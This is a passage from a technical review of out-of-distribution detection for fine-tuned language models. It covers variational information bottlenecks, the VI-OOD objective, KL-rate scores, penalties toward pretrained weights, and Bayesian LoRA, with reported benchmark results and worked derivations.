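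More recent work suggests that frozen models are getting better at near-OOD detection. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested frozen Qwen3 models with the marginal Mahalanobis score, which needs no class labels. On CLINC150, AUROC rose from 0.856 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 with 4 billion. The best earlier result in their comparison was 0.821, from a BERT model adapted to the ID data without intent labels. Podolskiy and colleagues reached a higher AUROC on CLINC150, 0.984, by fine-tuning RoBERTa with labels, though their set-up was different.

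Scale helped less when the OOD texts came from other datasets. With SST as the ID data, the largest Qwen3 model reached 0.951, below both the adapted BERT (0.981) and a frozen BERT (0.965). *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) likewise found that the score's performance in vision models varies widely with the pretraining data and the kind of fine-tuning.

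Barkley and colleagues did not fine-tune any Qwen3 model, so their results cannot show whether fine-tuning would still weaken a Qwen3 model's detection of background shifts. A direct test would compare the same large model before and after fine-tuning on dataset pairs such as SST-2 and IMDB, with both a classifier head and generative training.

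## Variational penalties on the learned representation

Ordinary fine-tuning trains an embedding only to predict the label, so the embedding may keep or lose other information about the text, including details that a detector could use. Variational methods control which information is kept by encoding each text as a random vector, called a latent code, from which the model predicts the label. The variational information bottleneck penalises information in the code, so the model discards what it does not need to predict the label. VI-OOD, which Zhan and colleagues designed for detection, applies the same penalty but also trains the code to reconstruct the model's own embeddings of the text.

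### The variational information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a general principle for learning a code Z that says a lot about the label Y and little else about the input X. The objective is to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X).

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The coefficient β ≥ 0 sets how heavily the objective penalizes information about the input in the code. A neural network cannot compute I(Z; X) exactly, because that requires the distribution of codes over all possible inputs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) replaced the objective with a bound that a developer can estimate from individual training examples.

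Write h for the embedding of a text and z for its latent code. For each training example, the method works as follows:

1. The language model turns the text x into the embedding h.
2. Small added layers turn h into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every dimension of the code. These define a Gaussian distribution, q(z | x).
3. The model draws random noise ε from a standard Gaussian and computes the code z = μ + σ·ε.
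4. The classifier head predicts the label from z alone.
5. The loss adds a KL penalty to the usual cross-entropy:

L = −log p(y | z) + β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

The prior p(z) is the same for every text and is usually a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension. The noise in step 3 has no learned parameters, so gradients can pass through μ and σ to the rest of the model. After training, a system can use the mean μ instead of a random draw.

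Averaged over all texts, the KL term equals I(Z; X) plus the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. That divergence is never negative, so the averaged KL term is an upper bound on the information the code carries about the text.

### What a dimension of the code costs

For a standard Gaussian prior and independent dimensions, the penalty has a simple formula:

KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) = ½ Σ_k ( μ_k² + σ_k² − 1 − log σ_k² ).

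The penalty on a dimension with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 is ½ (4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 2.32 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, but the dimension is then noise that carries no information about the text.

The slope of the penalty is μ with respect to the mean and σ − 1/σ with respect to the standard deviation. Both slopes are zero only at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the penalty pushes every dimension towards that point. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this when a dimension helps predict the label. It does not counteract it for a dimension that encodes only the length of a film review, which hardly affects the sentiment label, so training moves that dimension to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every review, and it no longer encodes length.

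The weight β determines how much precision the representation keeps. Suppose one dimension encodes sentiment, with mean 2 for positive reviews, mean −2 for negative ones and a standard deviation of 0.5. Moving the means to 1 and −1 lowers the KL divergence from a standard normal prior from 2.32 to 0.82 nats. It also puts about 2% of draws on the wrong side of zero, which raises the cross-entropy by roughly 0.06. With β = 0.1, the move reduces the weighted penalty by 0.15, so the total loss falls. With β = 0.01, the reduction is only 0.015, so the means stay farther apart.

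If β is too large, the code collapses. Every dimension goes to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every text, so the classifier can only predict how common each label is, and any OOD score computed from z has an expected AUROC of 0.5. A score computed from the embedding h might still work, because the penalty affects h only indirectly.

For the loss above, β = 1 is already too large. The code cannot contain more information about the label than about the text, and the KL term is at least as large as the information about the text. An informative code therefore raises the penalty by at least as much as it lowers the cross-entropy, so ignoring the text gives the lowest possible loss. Useful values are often far smaller. In a 2026 experiment on handwritten digits, described below, β = 0.001 cut the average KL on familiar digits from 3,061 to 16 nats without lowering accuracy.

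### Better answers on shifted text

Most work on bottlenecks for fine-tuned language models aims to improve generalisation, meaning correct answers on unfamiliar inputs. In *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021) added a bottleneck to BERT. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples from SNLI or MNLI, two natural language inference datasets, and measured accuracy on 15 test sets.

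The bottleneck improved accuracy on 13 of the 15 test sets, whether the model was trained on SNLI or MNLI. The average gain was 5.5 percentage points with SNLI and 3.8 with MNLI. Some gains were much larger, such as 12.5 points on SciTail after training on SNLI. The 15 included the training dataset's own test data, so not all of them were out-of-distribution.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned β and the other settings for each target dataset, using labelled development data from that dataset. A developer facing unknown inputs could not do this. But this tuning alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights improved average accuracy by only about one point.

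They also tested whether the bottleneck removes information. In SNLI and MNLI, the wording of the second sentence often gives away the label, so a model can score well without comparing the two sentences. They froze the fine-tuned encoders and trained new classifiers that saw only the second sentence. On SNLI development data, these classifiers were 53.7% accurate with ordinary BERT and 36.7% accurate with the bottleneck, compared with about 33% for guessing. The bottleneck had made the label much harder to predict from the representation of the second sentence alone.

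Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested the added layers without the KL penalty by setting β to zero on three small datasets. The layers alone supplied more than half of the total gain on each dataset. On RTE, accuracy was 67.9% for ordinary BERT, 69.6% with the layers alone and 70.5% with the full bottleneck. The benefit also shrank with more data, falling on IMDB from 4.1 points with 200 training examples to 0.2 points with 6,000.

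None of these results measures detection. A bottleneck may help a model treat an unfamiliar dataset like its training data, which could make the two harder to tell apart. If the code no longer records whether a review is about a film or a book, the sentiment classifier may do better on books, but the detector can no longer use that difference to identify them.

Other bottlenecks for pretrained models change how the penalty works:

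- Pichler, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *A Differential Entropy Estimator for Training Neural Networks*, estimate the information in the code without comparing it to a fixed Gaussian. In the sentiment example with means 2 and −2, the label accounts for at most 0.69 of the 2.32 nats, and the rest comes from the mismatch between two clusters of codes and a single Gaussian. Their estimator avoids this extra charge. It raised BERT's accuracy on RTE from 70.9% with the standard penalty to 72.3%.
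- Fehr and Henderson (2023), in *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers*, put the bottleneck inside attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Longer texts have more token vectors, so the size of this representation is not fixed, which is why they call it nonparametric. They add noise to the vectors and let attention place some weight on an uninformative prior instead of the text.
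- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, apply a bottleneck to word-level features to protect against adversarial changes in wording.

Fehr and Henderson applied their method after training, without updating any of the model's original weights. It raised the ROUGE-L score (overlap with a reference summary) of a summariser trained on Xsum news articles from 18.3 to 21.9 on dialogues, while the score on Xsum itself fell only from 36.4 to 36.3. Gains were small for a summariser trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and too much noise made the summaries worse. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Models with NVIB for Improved Generalisation* (Fehr, Baia and colleagues, 2025) later used the nonparametric bottleneck during fine-tuning and reported better generalisation in speech, text, graph and image tasks. These studies also measured task performance and did not test whether the models can flag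 unfamiliar inputs.

### The KL term as an OOD score

A trained bottleneck supplies an OOD score of its own. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, used the KL term for each input, which they call the rate. With the sign reversed so that higher means more familiar, the score is

S_rate(x) = −KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

Training keeps the KL term low on ID inputs. An unfamiliar input may make the encoder produce unusual means or standard deviations, which would raise the KL term. But the loss doesn't guarantee this, because training includes no OOD inputs. The encoder could map a recipe to an ordinary code, or even to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension, which would give the recipe the highest possible score.

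Alemi and colleagues trained an image classifier with a three-dimensional code on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Their prior was a learned mixture of 200 Gaussians, which can fit the distribution of training codes much more closely than a single Gaussian. They compared the rate with the entropy of the predicted label probabilities, which is high when the classifier is uncertain. For one baseline, they also divided the logits by a temperature of 100 before the softmax. The table gives AUROC.

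| OOD images | Ordinary model, entropy | Ordinary model, entropy with temperature | Bottleneck, entropy | Bottleneck, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 73.2% | 88.9% | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Clothing, flipped left to right | 66.0% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Clothing, upside down | 85.6% | 92.1% | 86.4% | 89.7% |

The rate detected out-of-distribution inputs better than either plain entropy score on all four datasets. Temperature scaling, which needs no change to training, was still better than the rate on noise and upside-down clothing.

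The rate and the entropy measure different things. The bottleneck's entropy detected misclassified clothing with an AUROC of 91.2%, compared with 84.7% for its rate. One picture of a handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate even though the classifier labeled it correctly and with confidence. Other images had a low rate but an uncertain label. A system could therefore use the rate to flag unfamiliar inputs and the entropy to flag ambiguous ones.

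In *VNDUQE*, Gondkar, Radha and Deng (2026) tested this division on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained a small network with a 256-dimensional code on every digit except 8, which they held out as a new class. The table compares AUROC for the maximum softmax probability (MSP), with and without the KL penalty, and for the KL term itself.

| OOD images | MSP, β = 0 | MSP, β = 0.001 | KL term, β = 0.001 |
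|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out digit 8 | 0.894 | 0.939 | 0.688 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.878 | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| Uniform noise | 0.884 | 0.507 | 1.000 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.742 | 0.880 | 0.808 |

The KL term separated noise from digits perfectly but was much less effective at detecting the new digit, 8. Its average was lower for 8s (13.4 nats) than for familiar digits (16.0). Gondkar and colleagues suggest that an 8 consists of loops the encoder has already learned from other digits, so its code is ordinary. Because the score treats a high KL as a sign of novelty, the lower average seems inconsistent with an AUROC above 0.5, although an uneven spread of values could produce both results. When they held out each of the ten digits in turn, AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.84 for the KL term and from 0.87 to 0.96 for entropy.

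Compression also made MSP almost useless on noise, where its AUROC fell from about 0.88 to between 0.51 and 0.57. A developer who adds a bottleneck but keeps using MSP could therefore end up with a worse detector.

Gondkar and colleagues combined the signals by flagging an input when either its KL term or its entropy was too high. Average AUROC rose to 0.953, though on the held-out 8 the combination did worse than entropy alone (0.863 against 0.941). They also report that it caught 92% of OOD inputs with 5% false alarms, compared with 60% for MSP without compression. But they set each threshold to flag 5% of familiar inputs, so the combination would flag 5% to 10% of them, which may account for part of its advantage over MSP.

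These image results suggest that a KL score could be useful for detecting far OOD text but unreliable for detecting new intents in a familiar domain. Text is a harder test because a pretrained encoder already handles the words and grammar of a recipe well. In that respect, a recipe is more like the held-out digit than random noise.

### Deriving the VI-OOD objective

Zhan and colleagues observe that a classifier learns only p(y | x), the probability of a label given a text. This objective does not require it to model the texts themselves. VI-OOD instead aims to maximise the joint probability p(x, y), which equals p(y | x)·p(x).

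To introduce the latent code, they assume that the label depends on the text only through z. The joint probability is then an integral over all possible codes:

p(x, y) = ∫ p(y | z) · p(x | z) · p(z) dz.

The integral is too hard to compute directly. Multiplying and dividing by q(z | x) turns it into an average over codes that the encoder produces:

log p(x, y) = log E_q[ p(y | z) · p(x | z) · p(z) / q(z | x) ].

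The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound:

log p(x, y) ≥ E_q[log p(y | z)] + E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term on the right trains the code to predict the label, and the second trains it to reconstruct the text. The third is the bottleneck's penalty with β = 1. The reconstruction term encourages an informative code. Without it, the formula would reduce to the bottleneck loss with β = 1, where the best code ignores the text.

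The KL term is an upper bound on the information that the code has about the text, so reducing it limits that information, but accurate reconstruction requires a lot of it. Suppose a dimension records whether a text is long or short and adds 0.82 nats to the KL term. In a pure bottleneck, training would remove that information if length does not help predict the label, whereas VI-OOD would keep it if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 0.82 nats.

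### What VI-OOD reconstructs

An image model can reconstruct pixels, but Zhan and colleagues argue that a text's tokens are a poor target because they are only entries from a fixed dictionary. The intermediate layers of the transformer contain information about meaning in context, and in their earlier test on RoBERTa-large the middle layers also detected OOD text best. The most useful layers differed between ID datasets, so the method learns a mixture:

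t = s_0·h_0 + s_1·h_1 + … + s_{L−1}·h_{L−1}.

Here h_l is the embedding of the start-of-text token at layer l, L is the number of layers, and training sets the weights s_l. The encoder computes the code from the last layer, and a single feed-forward block then reconstructs t from the code. For the reconstruction to be accurate, the code has to include information from earlier layers that ordinary fine-tuning might discard.

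The derivation bounds the probability of the text x, but training maximises the probability of t, which changes as the model learns. In principle, training could make reconstruction easier by making t less informative. If all the weights went to zero, t would be a vector of zeros and the decoder could reconstruct it without any code. Zhan and colleagues found clearly different patterns of weights for the four ID datasets, so the mixture seems to have adapted to the data. However, the main text describes no constraint that would prevent t from losing some information.

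At test time, VI-OOD draws one code for each text and uses it both to predict the label and to compute a standard OOD score, such as the Mahalanobis distance. It needs neither the decoder nor an estimate of p(x), so it avoids scoring texts by likelihood, which can rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

### Results on RoBERTa-large

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large for 20 epochs on each of four ID datasets and averaged the results over five runs. For each ID dataset, the OOD data were the other three datasets plus four from translation and natural language inference. They gradually raised the weight of the variational terms during training, a common precaution against collapse.

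The table gives FPR95 for the Mahalanobis score after training with cross-entropy alone, with an added contrastive loss (covered in a later section), and with VI-OOD.

| ID data | Cross-entropy | Contrastive | VI-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11.50% | 2.98% | 3.62% |
| IMDB | 0.70% | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| TREC-10 | 4.87% | 0.97% | 0.79% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7.77% | 5.89% | 0.61% |
| Average of the four rows | 6.21% | 2.47% | 1.31% |

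VI-OOD removed about four-fifths of the errors that remained with cross-entropy. Its lead over the contrastive loss is less certain. The paper reports an average of 3.93% for the contrastive method, but the four values in its table average 2.47%. The reported average AUROC for the same method is 99.17%, but it should be 99.42% according to the table. Either the individual results or the averages must contain an error.

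If the individual results are right, VI-OOD's advantage comes almost entirely from 20 Newsgroups. On the other three datasets, the contrastive method had a lower average FPR95 (1.33% vs. 1.54%). Both methods made few errors on these datasets, so the differences are small in absolute terms.

VI-OOD also lowered average FPR95 for the other scores, from 9.8% to 3.0% for cosine similarity, from 36.8% to 27.0% for MSP and from 37.9% to 24.8% for energy. MSP and energy, which are based on the classifier's outputs, still had a much higher FPR95 than the distance-based scores. On 20 Newsgroups, VI-OOD slightly lowered the AUROC of MSP and energy and reduced their AUPR by seven to nine points.

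The change in objective had little effect on classification. Accuracy rose from 96.2% to 96.4% on SST-2 and fell by 0.6 to 0.8 points on the other three datasets.

### Results on LLaMA-2-7B

Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on two ID datasets with LLaMA-2-7B, using LoRA and a classifier head. With SST-2 as the ID data, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose from 46% to 95%. The table gives FPR95 for all four scores.

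| Score | SST-2, cross-entropy | SST-2, VI-OOD | TREC-10, cross-entropy | TREC-10, VI-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.4% | 65.3% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Energy | 67.8% | 66.9% | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Cosine | 26.5% | 7.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.4% | 12.5% | 71.9% | 0.1% |

The rise from 46% to 95% overstates the practical benefit, because a developer would not have chosen a score that did worse than guessing. Cosine similarity was the best alternative with cross-entropy, at an AUROC of 89%, and VI-OOD raised this to 96%. On TREC-10, the energy score worked almost perfectly without VI-OOD.

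Output-based scores got worse on TREC-10. Zhan and colleagues suggest that richer information in the representation helps distance-based scores but makes the logits more ambiguous. They did not test this explanation, and the same output-based scores improved on SST-2. Distance-based scores are probably the better choice with VI-OOD.

### Which part of the method helps

VI-OOD adds a random code, a KL penalty, a reconstruction loss and a learned mixture of layers, and it computes the OOD score from the code instead of the embedding. The main text has no ablation that separates these changes, so we can't conclude from the improvement that reconstruction preserved useful information. In the experiments of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, added layers without any KL penalty accounted for more than half of the gain in task performance, and the architectural changes in VI-OOD could have had a similar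 effect.

Using the code instead of the embedding could matter a lot on LLaMA-2-7B, where a Mahalanobis detector has to estimate a covariance matrix for 4,096-dimensional embeddings. If the code has fewer dimensions, or if the KL penalty makes its distribution closer to Gaussian, the same detector could work better even without any new information about the text.

A useful ablation would start with cross-entropy and add one component at a time: the random code, the KL penalty, reconstruction of the last layer, and finally reconstruction of the mixture. The version with the KL penalty but no reconstruction would need a β well below 1 to avoid collapse. Scoring both h and z in every version would show whether training had improved the embedding or the code merely suited the detector better.

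The comparison also lacks a frozen model, even though all the OOD texts came from other datasets, a setting where frozen models tend to do well. In Uppaal and colleagues' tests, a detector based on frozen RoBERTa-base accepted almost no OOD texts on two such dataset pairs. RoBERTa-large may behave differently, but without a frozen baseline it is unclear whether VI-OOD improves on the pretrained embeddings or only repairs some of the damage from fine-tuning. Using a frozen model alongside the classifier might do as well without a new training objective.

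Zhan and colleagues also did not test new classes from the same domain, such as unseen banking intents. By their description, SST-2 and IMDB were each among the other's OOD datasets, which would be a background shift. The reported figures are averages over all the OOD datasets, so they do not show how VI-OOD performed on that pair.

### Compression or reconstruction

The two methods should have opposite effects on the detection of background shift. Sentiment classification does not require information about whether a review is about a film or a book, so a bottleneck should remove that information and make book reviews harder to detect. Reconstruction should keep the information if the target contains it. Fine-tuning already tends to weaken features that are irrelevant to the label, and a bottleneck would weaken them faster.

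Some work on detection nevertheless treats irrelevant information as harmful. *Out-of-Domain Intent Detection Considering Multi-Turn Dialogue Contexts* (2023) uses a bottleneck to recognise unknown intents in long conversations, where earlier turns can obscure what the user currently wants. The method makes two summaries of each dialogue, one that weights all tokens equally and one that adapts the weights to the input. An unsupervised loss removes superfluous information from both. Unknown intents are a semantic shift, so removing background information might help detect them even if it makes a new domain harder to detect.

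Evidence from images supports keeping more information about the input in the representation. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance Extended Information Bottleneck* (Jeong, 2023) extends the bottleneck to model nuisance information, the features of the input that the label does not need. Like VI-OOD, the method combines a classifier with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. On a benchmark for detecting novel objects, it raised the best AUROC from 78.4% to 87.2%. It also made the classifier more robust to corrupted images and changed backgrounds, so a model can keep nuisance information and still generalise well.

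Part of the conflict may depend on whether a detector uses the means of the code or random draws from it. Suppose training has switched off a dimension, so that each ID text has a mean near 0, with a spread of 0.05 across texts, and a standard deviation of 1. A book review has a mean of 0.5. This is ten times the spread, so it adds 100 to the squared distance in a Mahalanobis detector that uses the means. If the detector uses random draws, the added noise hides nearly all of this difference, and the dimension contributes on average about 1.25 for the book review and 1 for an ID text.

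Detection from a compressed code could therefore work poorly with a sampled code but well with the code's means. Zhan and colleagues sample one code per text and do not report results for the means. Using the means would also give a text the same score every time, whereas with sampling the same text can pass the threshold on one run and fail it on the next. But neither method can distinguish book reviews from film reviews if the encoder gives both the same means.

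Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi (2025), in *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, change the bottleneck to preserve information about whether an input is ID or OOD instead of information about its class. They add a KL term that pushes the two distributions apart, and apply the method to the features of an already trained network. In this framework, a feature that distinguishes films from books is worth keeping even if it carries no information about sentiment.

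The objective requires an assumption about the OOD distribution, and different assumptions lead to different detectors. Mondal and colleagues found that noisier OOD data required a stronger bottleneck, which corresponds to an existing method of clipping very large feature values. When the OOD features had heavier tails, the best transformation instead removed small values. A detector tuned to one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore discard the evidence needed to detect another.

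A controlled test on fine-tuned text models would vary the penalty weight β, with and without a reconstruction term, and measure detection separately on SST-2 against IMDB and on unseen intents from CLINC150. If compression removes useful background features, raising β should hurt detection on SST-2 against IMDB well before it affects detection of unseen intents, and adding reconstruction should reverse the decline.

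## Penalties that keep the model close to its pretrained state

Fine-tuning makes distance-based detectors worse at recognising background shift. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the loss of pretrained features that the labels do not require. If they are right, a penalty on moving away from the pretrained model should help. The training loss becomes

L = L_task + λ · D(model, pretrained model),

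where D is some measure of distance and λ sets its weight. At λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning. If λ is very large, the pretrained layers stay almost as they were and only the new classifier head learns.

He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, give some reason to expect these penalties to help. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on QQP, a set of question pairs labelled by whether the two questions mean the same, and tested it on Wikipedia passages. The classifier was more confident on these passages than on QQP throughout training, and its average confidence reached nearly 100% after three epochs. The pretrained model was much better calibrated at its own task of filling in masked words. With 15% of words masked, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 3 to 8 percentage points on seven datasets from different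 domains.

### Three measures of distance

The simplest penalty is the squared distance between the current weights w and the starting weights w₀, (λ/2)·‖w − w₀‖². *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) calls this penalty L2-SP. Ordinary weight decay penalises ‖w‖² instead, which pulls every weight towards zero and so away from its pretrained value. In image networks, L2-SP was much more effective than ordinary weight decay, though the paper measured accuracy on the new task and not out-of-distribution detection.

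Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, derive the same penalty from the pretraining loss. Near its minimum, this loss is roughly ½(w − w₀)ᵀH(w − w₀) plus a constant, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Estimating H requires the pretraining data, which developers often lack, so the method replaces it with a single constant γ for all weights. This leaves ½γ·‖w − w₀‖². Their optimiser, RecAdam, then phases the penalty out:

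L(t) = s(t)·L_task + (1 − s(t))·½γ·‖w − w₀‖², where s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))).

With k = 0.1 and t₀ = 250, both among the values tested, the penalty falls to half its full strength at training step 250 and to less than 1% by step 300. RecAdam beat ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-base on seven of eight language-understanding tasks. These tests did not cover out-of-distribution detection either.

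A second kind of penalty compares the outputs of the fine-tuned and pretrained models. For models that generate text, the penalty can be the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. A classifier has no direct equivalent, because the pretrained model has no probabilities for labels such as "positive" and "negative". He et al. therefore keep the part of RoBERTa that predicts masked words and penalise KL(p_pre‖p_ft) on those predictions while the classifier head learns the labels.

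The texts for this penalty can come from the fine-tuning dataset or from a general corpus. The penalty constrains the model only on the texts it uses, so if these are all film reviews, the model's predictions for recipes could still drift. The full method also penalises large embeddings and softens the training labels. On three tasks, it had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared, in both familiar and new domains. However, better calibration does not necessarily improve detection, as Arora and colleagues' results on Yelp show.

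For small weight changes Δw from the pretrained model, the KL divergence between the pretrained and fine-tuned models' outputs is approximately ½ΔwᵀFΔw, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the weights affect the output probabilities. An output penalty therefore acts like a weight penalty that is larger for changes to influential weights.

The third kind of penalty belongs to Bayesian fine-tuning, which replaces the single value of each weight with a distribution q(w). The variational version minimises

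−E_q[log p(labels | texts, w)] + KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) ),

where p(w) is a prior distribution chosen in advance. Suppose that q for one weight is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the prior is Gaussian with mean w₀ and standard deviation τ. The KL term is then

(μ − w₀)²/(2τ²) + ½( σ²/τ² − 1 − log(σ²/τ²) ).

The first part of the KL term is the L2-SP penalty with λ = 1/τ², and the second keeps σ from shrinking to zero. *BLoB* (2024) learns such a distribution over LoRA weights during fine-tuning. Because LoRA leaves the pretrained weights fixed, a prior centred on zero for the added matrices is centred on the pretrained model. This KL term applies to the weights, whereas the bottleneck in the previous section applies a KL term to each text's code.

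### Testing the hypothesis on RoBERTa

Chen and colleagues tested three ways of preserving pretrained features, using RoBERTa-base and the same four background shifts and four semantic shifts as before. The table gives the average FPR95 for the Mahalanobis score.

| Training | Type of change | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| RecAdam | penalty that fades out | 78.4% | 33.1% |
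| Learning rate of the head × 10 | training schedule | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | training schedule | 60.3% | 41.6% |
| Frozen model | no fine-tuning | 29.9% | 70.7% |

Only RecAdam uses a penalty. Of the other two methods, one trains the new classifier head faster than the other layers, and one trains it first while those layers stay frozen. The head starts with random weights, so its first gradients push the embeddings in arbitrary directions. Both methods let the head fit the pretrained embeddings better before they change much.

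Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), which studied accuracy on shifted images. Average accuracy on ten datasets of such images was 68.9% with this method, 66.2% with linear probing alone and 59.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

The method recovered about 41% of the detection performance that fine-tuning had lost under background shift and gave up about 21% of what fine-tuning had gained under semantic shift. This is a reasonable tradeoff, but its average FPR95 over all eight benchmarks was 50.9%, no better than the frozen model's 50.3%. GNOME, which averages the scores of the frozen and fine-tuned models, reached 36.5%.

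The small effect of RecAdam is weak evidence about a lasting penalty, because RecAdam's penalty fades during training. Fine-tuning on SST-2 took up to about 2,160 steps in these experiments. Even with the slowest schedule from the original RecAdam paper, the penalty would be practically zero by step 1,200, and the features could erode during the remaining steps. Chen and colleagues do not report their settings, and they did not vary the penalty's strength. A constant L2-SP penalty might do better. As its weight grows, its results must approach those of the frozen model, including the poor detection of new classes, so the useful weights would lie between zero and that extreme.

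Another of their results suggests that keeping the pretrained features may not be enough. When they concatenated or averaged the frozen and fine-tuned embeddings before computing the distance, FPR95 under semantic shift was about 20 points worse than when they averaged the two scores. The concatenated vector still contained all the fine-tuned features, so the distance must have made poorer use of them. A penalty that preserved old features alongside new ones in a single embedding could have the same problem.

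### An output penalty and the likelihood ratio

An output penalty directly affects the score of a detector that uses the likelihood ratio, log p_ft(x) − log p_pre(x). This score averages KL(p_ft‖p_pre) over text from the fine-tuned model and −KL(p_pre‖p_ft) over text from the pretrained model, so the gap between the averages is the sum of the two divergences. A KL penalty tends to narrow this gap. If the penalty is so strong that the models become identical, every text scores zero and AUROC is 0.5.

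Narrowing the gap between the two groups' mean scores also changes the spread of the scores, so AUROC does not fall in proportion to the gap. Suppose the score is a log-likelihood ratio that is normally distributed with equal variance in both groups. Its standard deviation is then the square root of the gap. A gap of 16 gives a standard deviation of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998. If the penalty cuts the gap to 4, the standard deviation falls to 2 and AUROC to 0.92. At a gap of 1, AUROC is 0.76.

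In one ideal case the penalty does no harm at all. Suppose a developer minimises the cross-entropy on ID text plus β·KL(p_pre‖p_ft), and the model can represent any distribution. Apart from a constant, the KL term is the cross-entropy on text from the pretrained model, so the result is the same as training on a mixture of the two sources:

p_ft = (P_in + β·p_pre)/(1 + β).

If r = P_in/p_pre, the score becomes log( (r + β)/(1 + β) ). This increases with r for any β, so changing β doesn't affect the ranking of texts or the AUROC.

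However, the penalty makes the order of the scores easier to reverse. For example, suppose a slightly unusual film review has r = 3 and a recipe has r = 0.01. Without a penalty, the review's score is 5.7 higher than the recipe's. With β = 9, it is only 0.3 higher, and a small error in either model's probabilities could reverse the two. How much detection suffers in practice depends on the size of such errors, which cannot be calculated from the formula.

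Reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty as well, but it covers the model's responses and not the prompts. For each prompt q, training maximises the average reward R(q, a) of the answers a, minus β·KL( p_ft(· | q) ‖ p_pre(· | q) ). If training reaches the optimum,

log p_ft(a | q) − log p_pre(a | q) = R(q, a)/β − log Z(q),

where Z(q) is a normalising constant for the prompt. The likelihood ratio of an answer then reflects how its reward compares with that of other answers to the same prompt. It need not reflect how familiar the prompt is. Neither the reward nor the penalty involves the probability of the prompt's own tokens, so log p_ft(q) can drift at no direct cost. A small KL value during training is therefore no guide to how well a ratio computed on prompts will work.

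*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also measures KL on responses, though its models are trained to detect invented facts, without reinforcement learning. The original model wrote answers to 750 prompts, and the researchers averaged the KL between the LoRA-adapted and original models over the answer tokens. Raising the weight of a KL penalty changed the outputs smoothly and predictably, whereas raising the weight of an ordinary language-modelling loss sometimes increased the KL instead of reducing it. A developer can therefore control drift more easily with the KL penalty.

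No published experiment seems to measure OOD detection under a KL penalty on the model's outputs, for classifiers or generative models. He et al. come closest with a classifier, but their stated aim and main results concern calibration.

### Bayesian low-rank fine-tuning

Researchers have measured detection with Bayesian versions of LoRA. A common one is Laplace-LoRA, from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). It adds uncertainty after ordinary fine-tuning:

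1. Fine-tune the LoRA weights as usual.
2. Estimate the curvature F of the training loss at the resulting weights.
3. Treat the weights as Gaussian around those values, with covariance (F + λI)⁻¹. Here λ is the prior precision, the inverse of the prior variance.
4. For a new text, compute J, the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The logits are then approximately Gaussian with covariance J(F + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ.
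5. Draw many samples of the logits and apply softmax to each.

In directions where the training data determine the weights well, F is large and the weights hardly vary. In other directions, their variance is close to 1/λ. If the logits for a recipe depend mainly on those other directions, the predictions sampled for it will differ widely. On Llama 2 7B, collecting the curvature increased training time by 2% to 14%.

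The prior precision thus controls how uncertain the model is about unfamiliar text. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, estimate it before fine-tuning. They measure the pretrained model's prediction error on each training example. A change in the weights would shift predictions similarly for examples with similar gradients, so these examples should have related errors. The strength of this relation shows how much the weights need to change for the task, and they use it to calculate λ. The estimate takes at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

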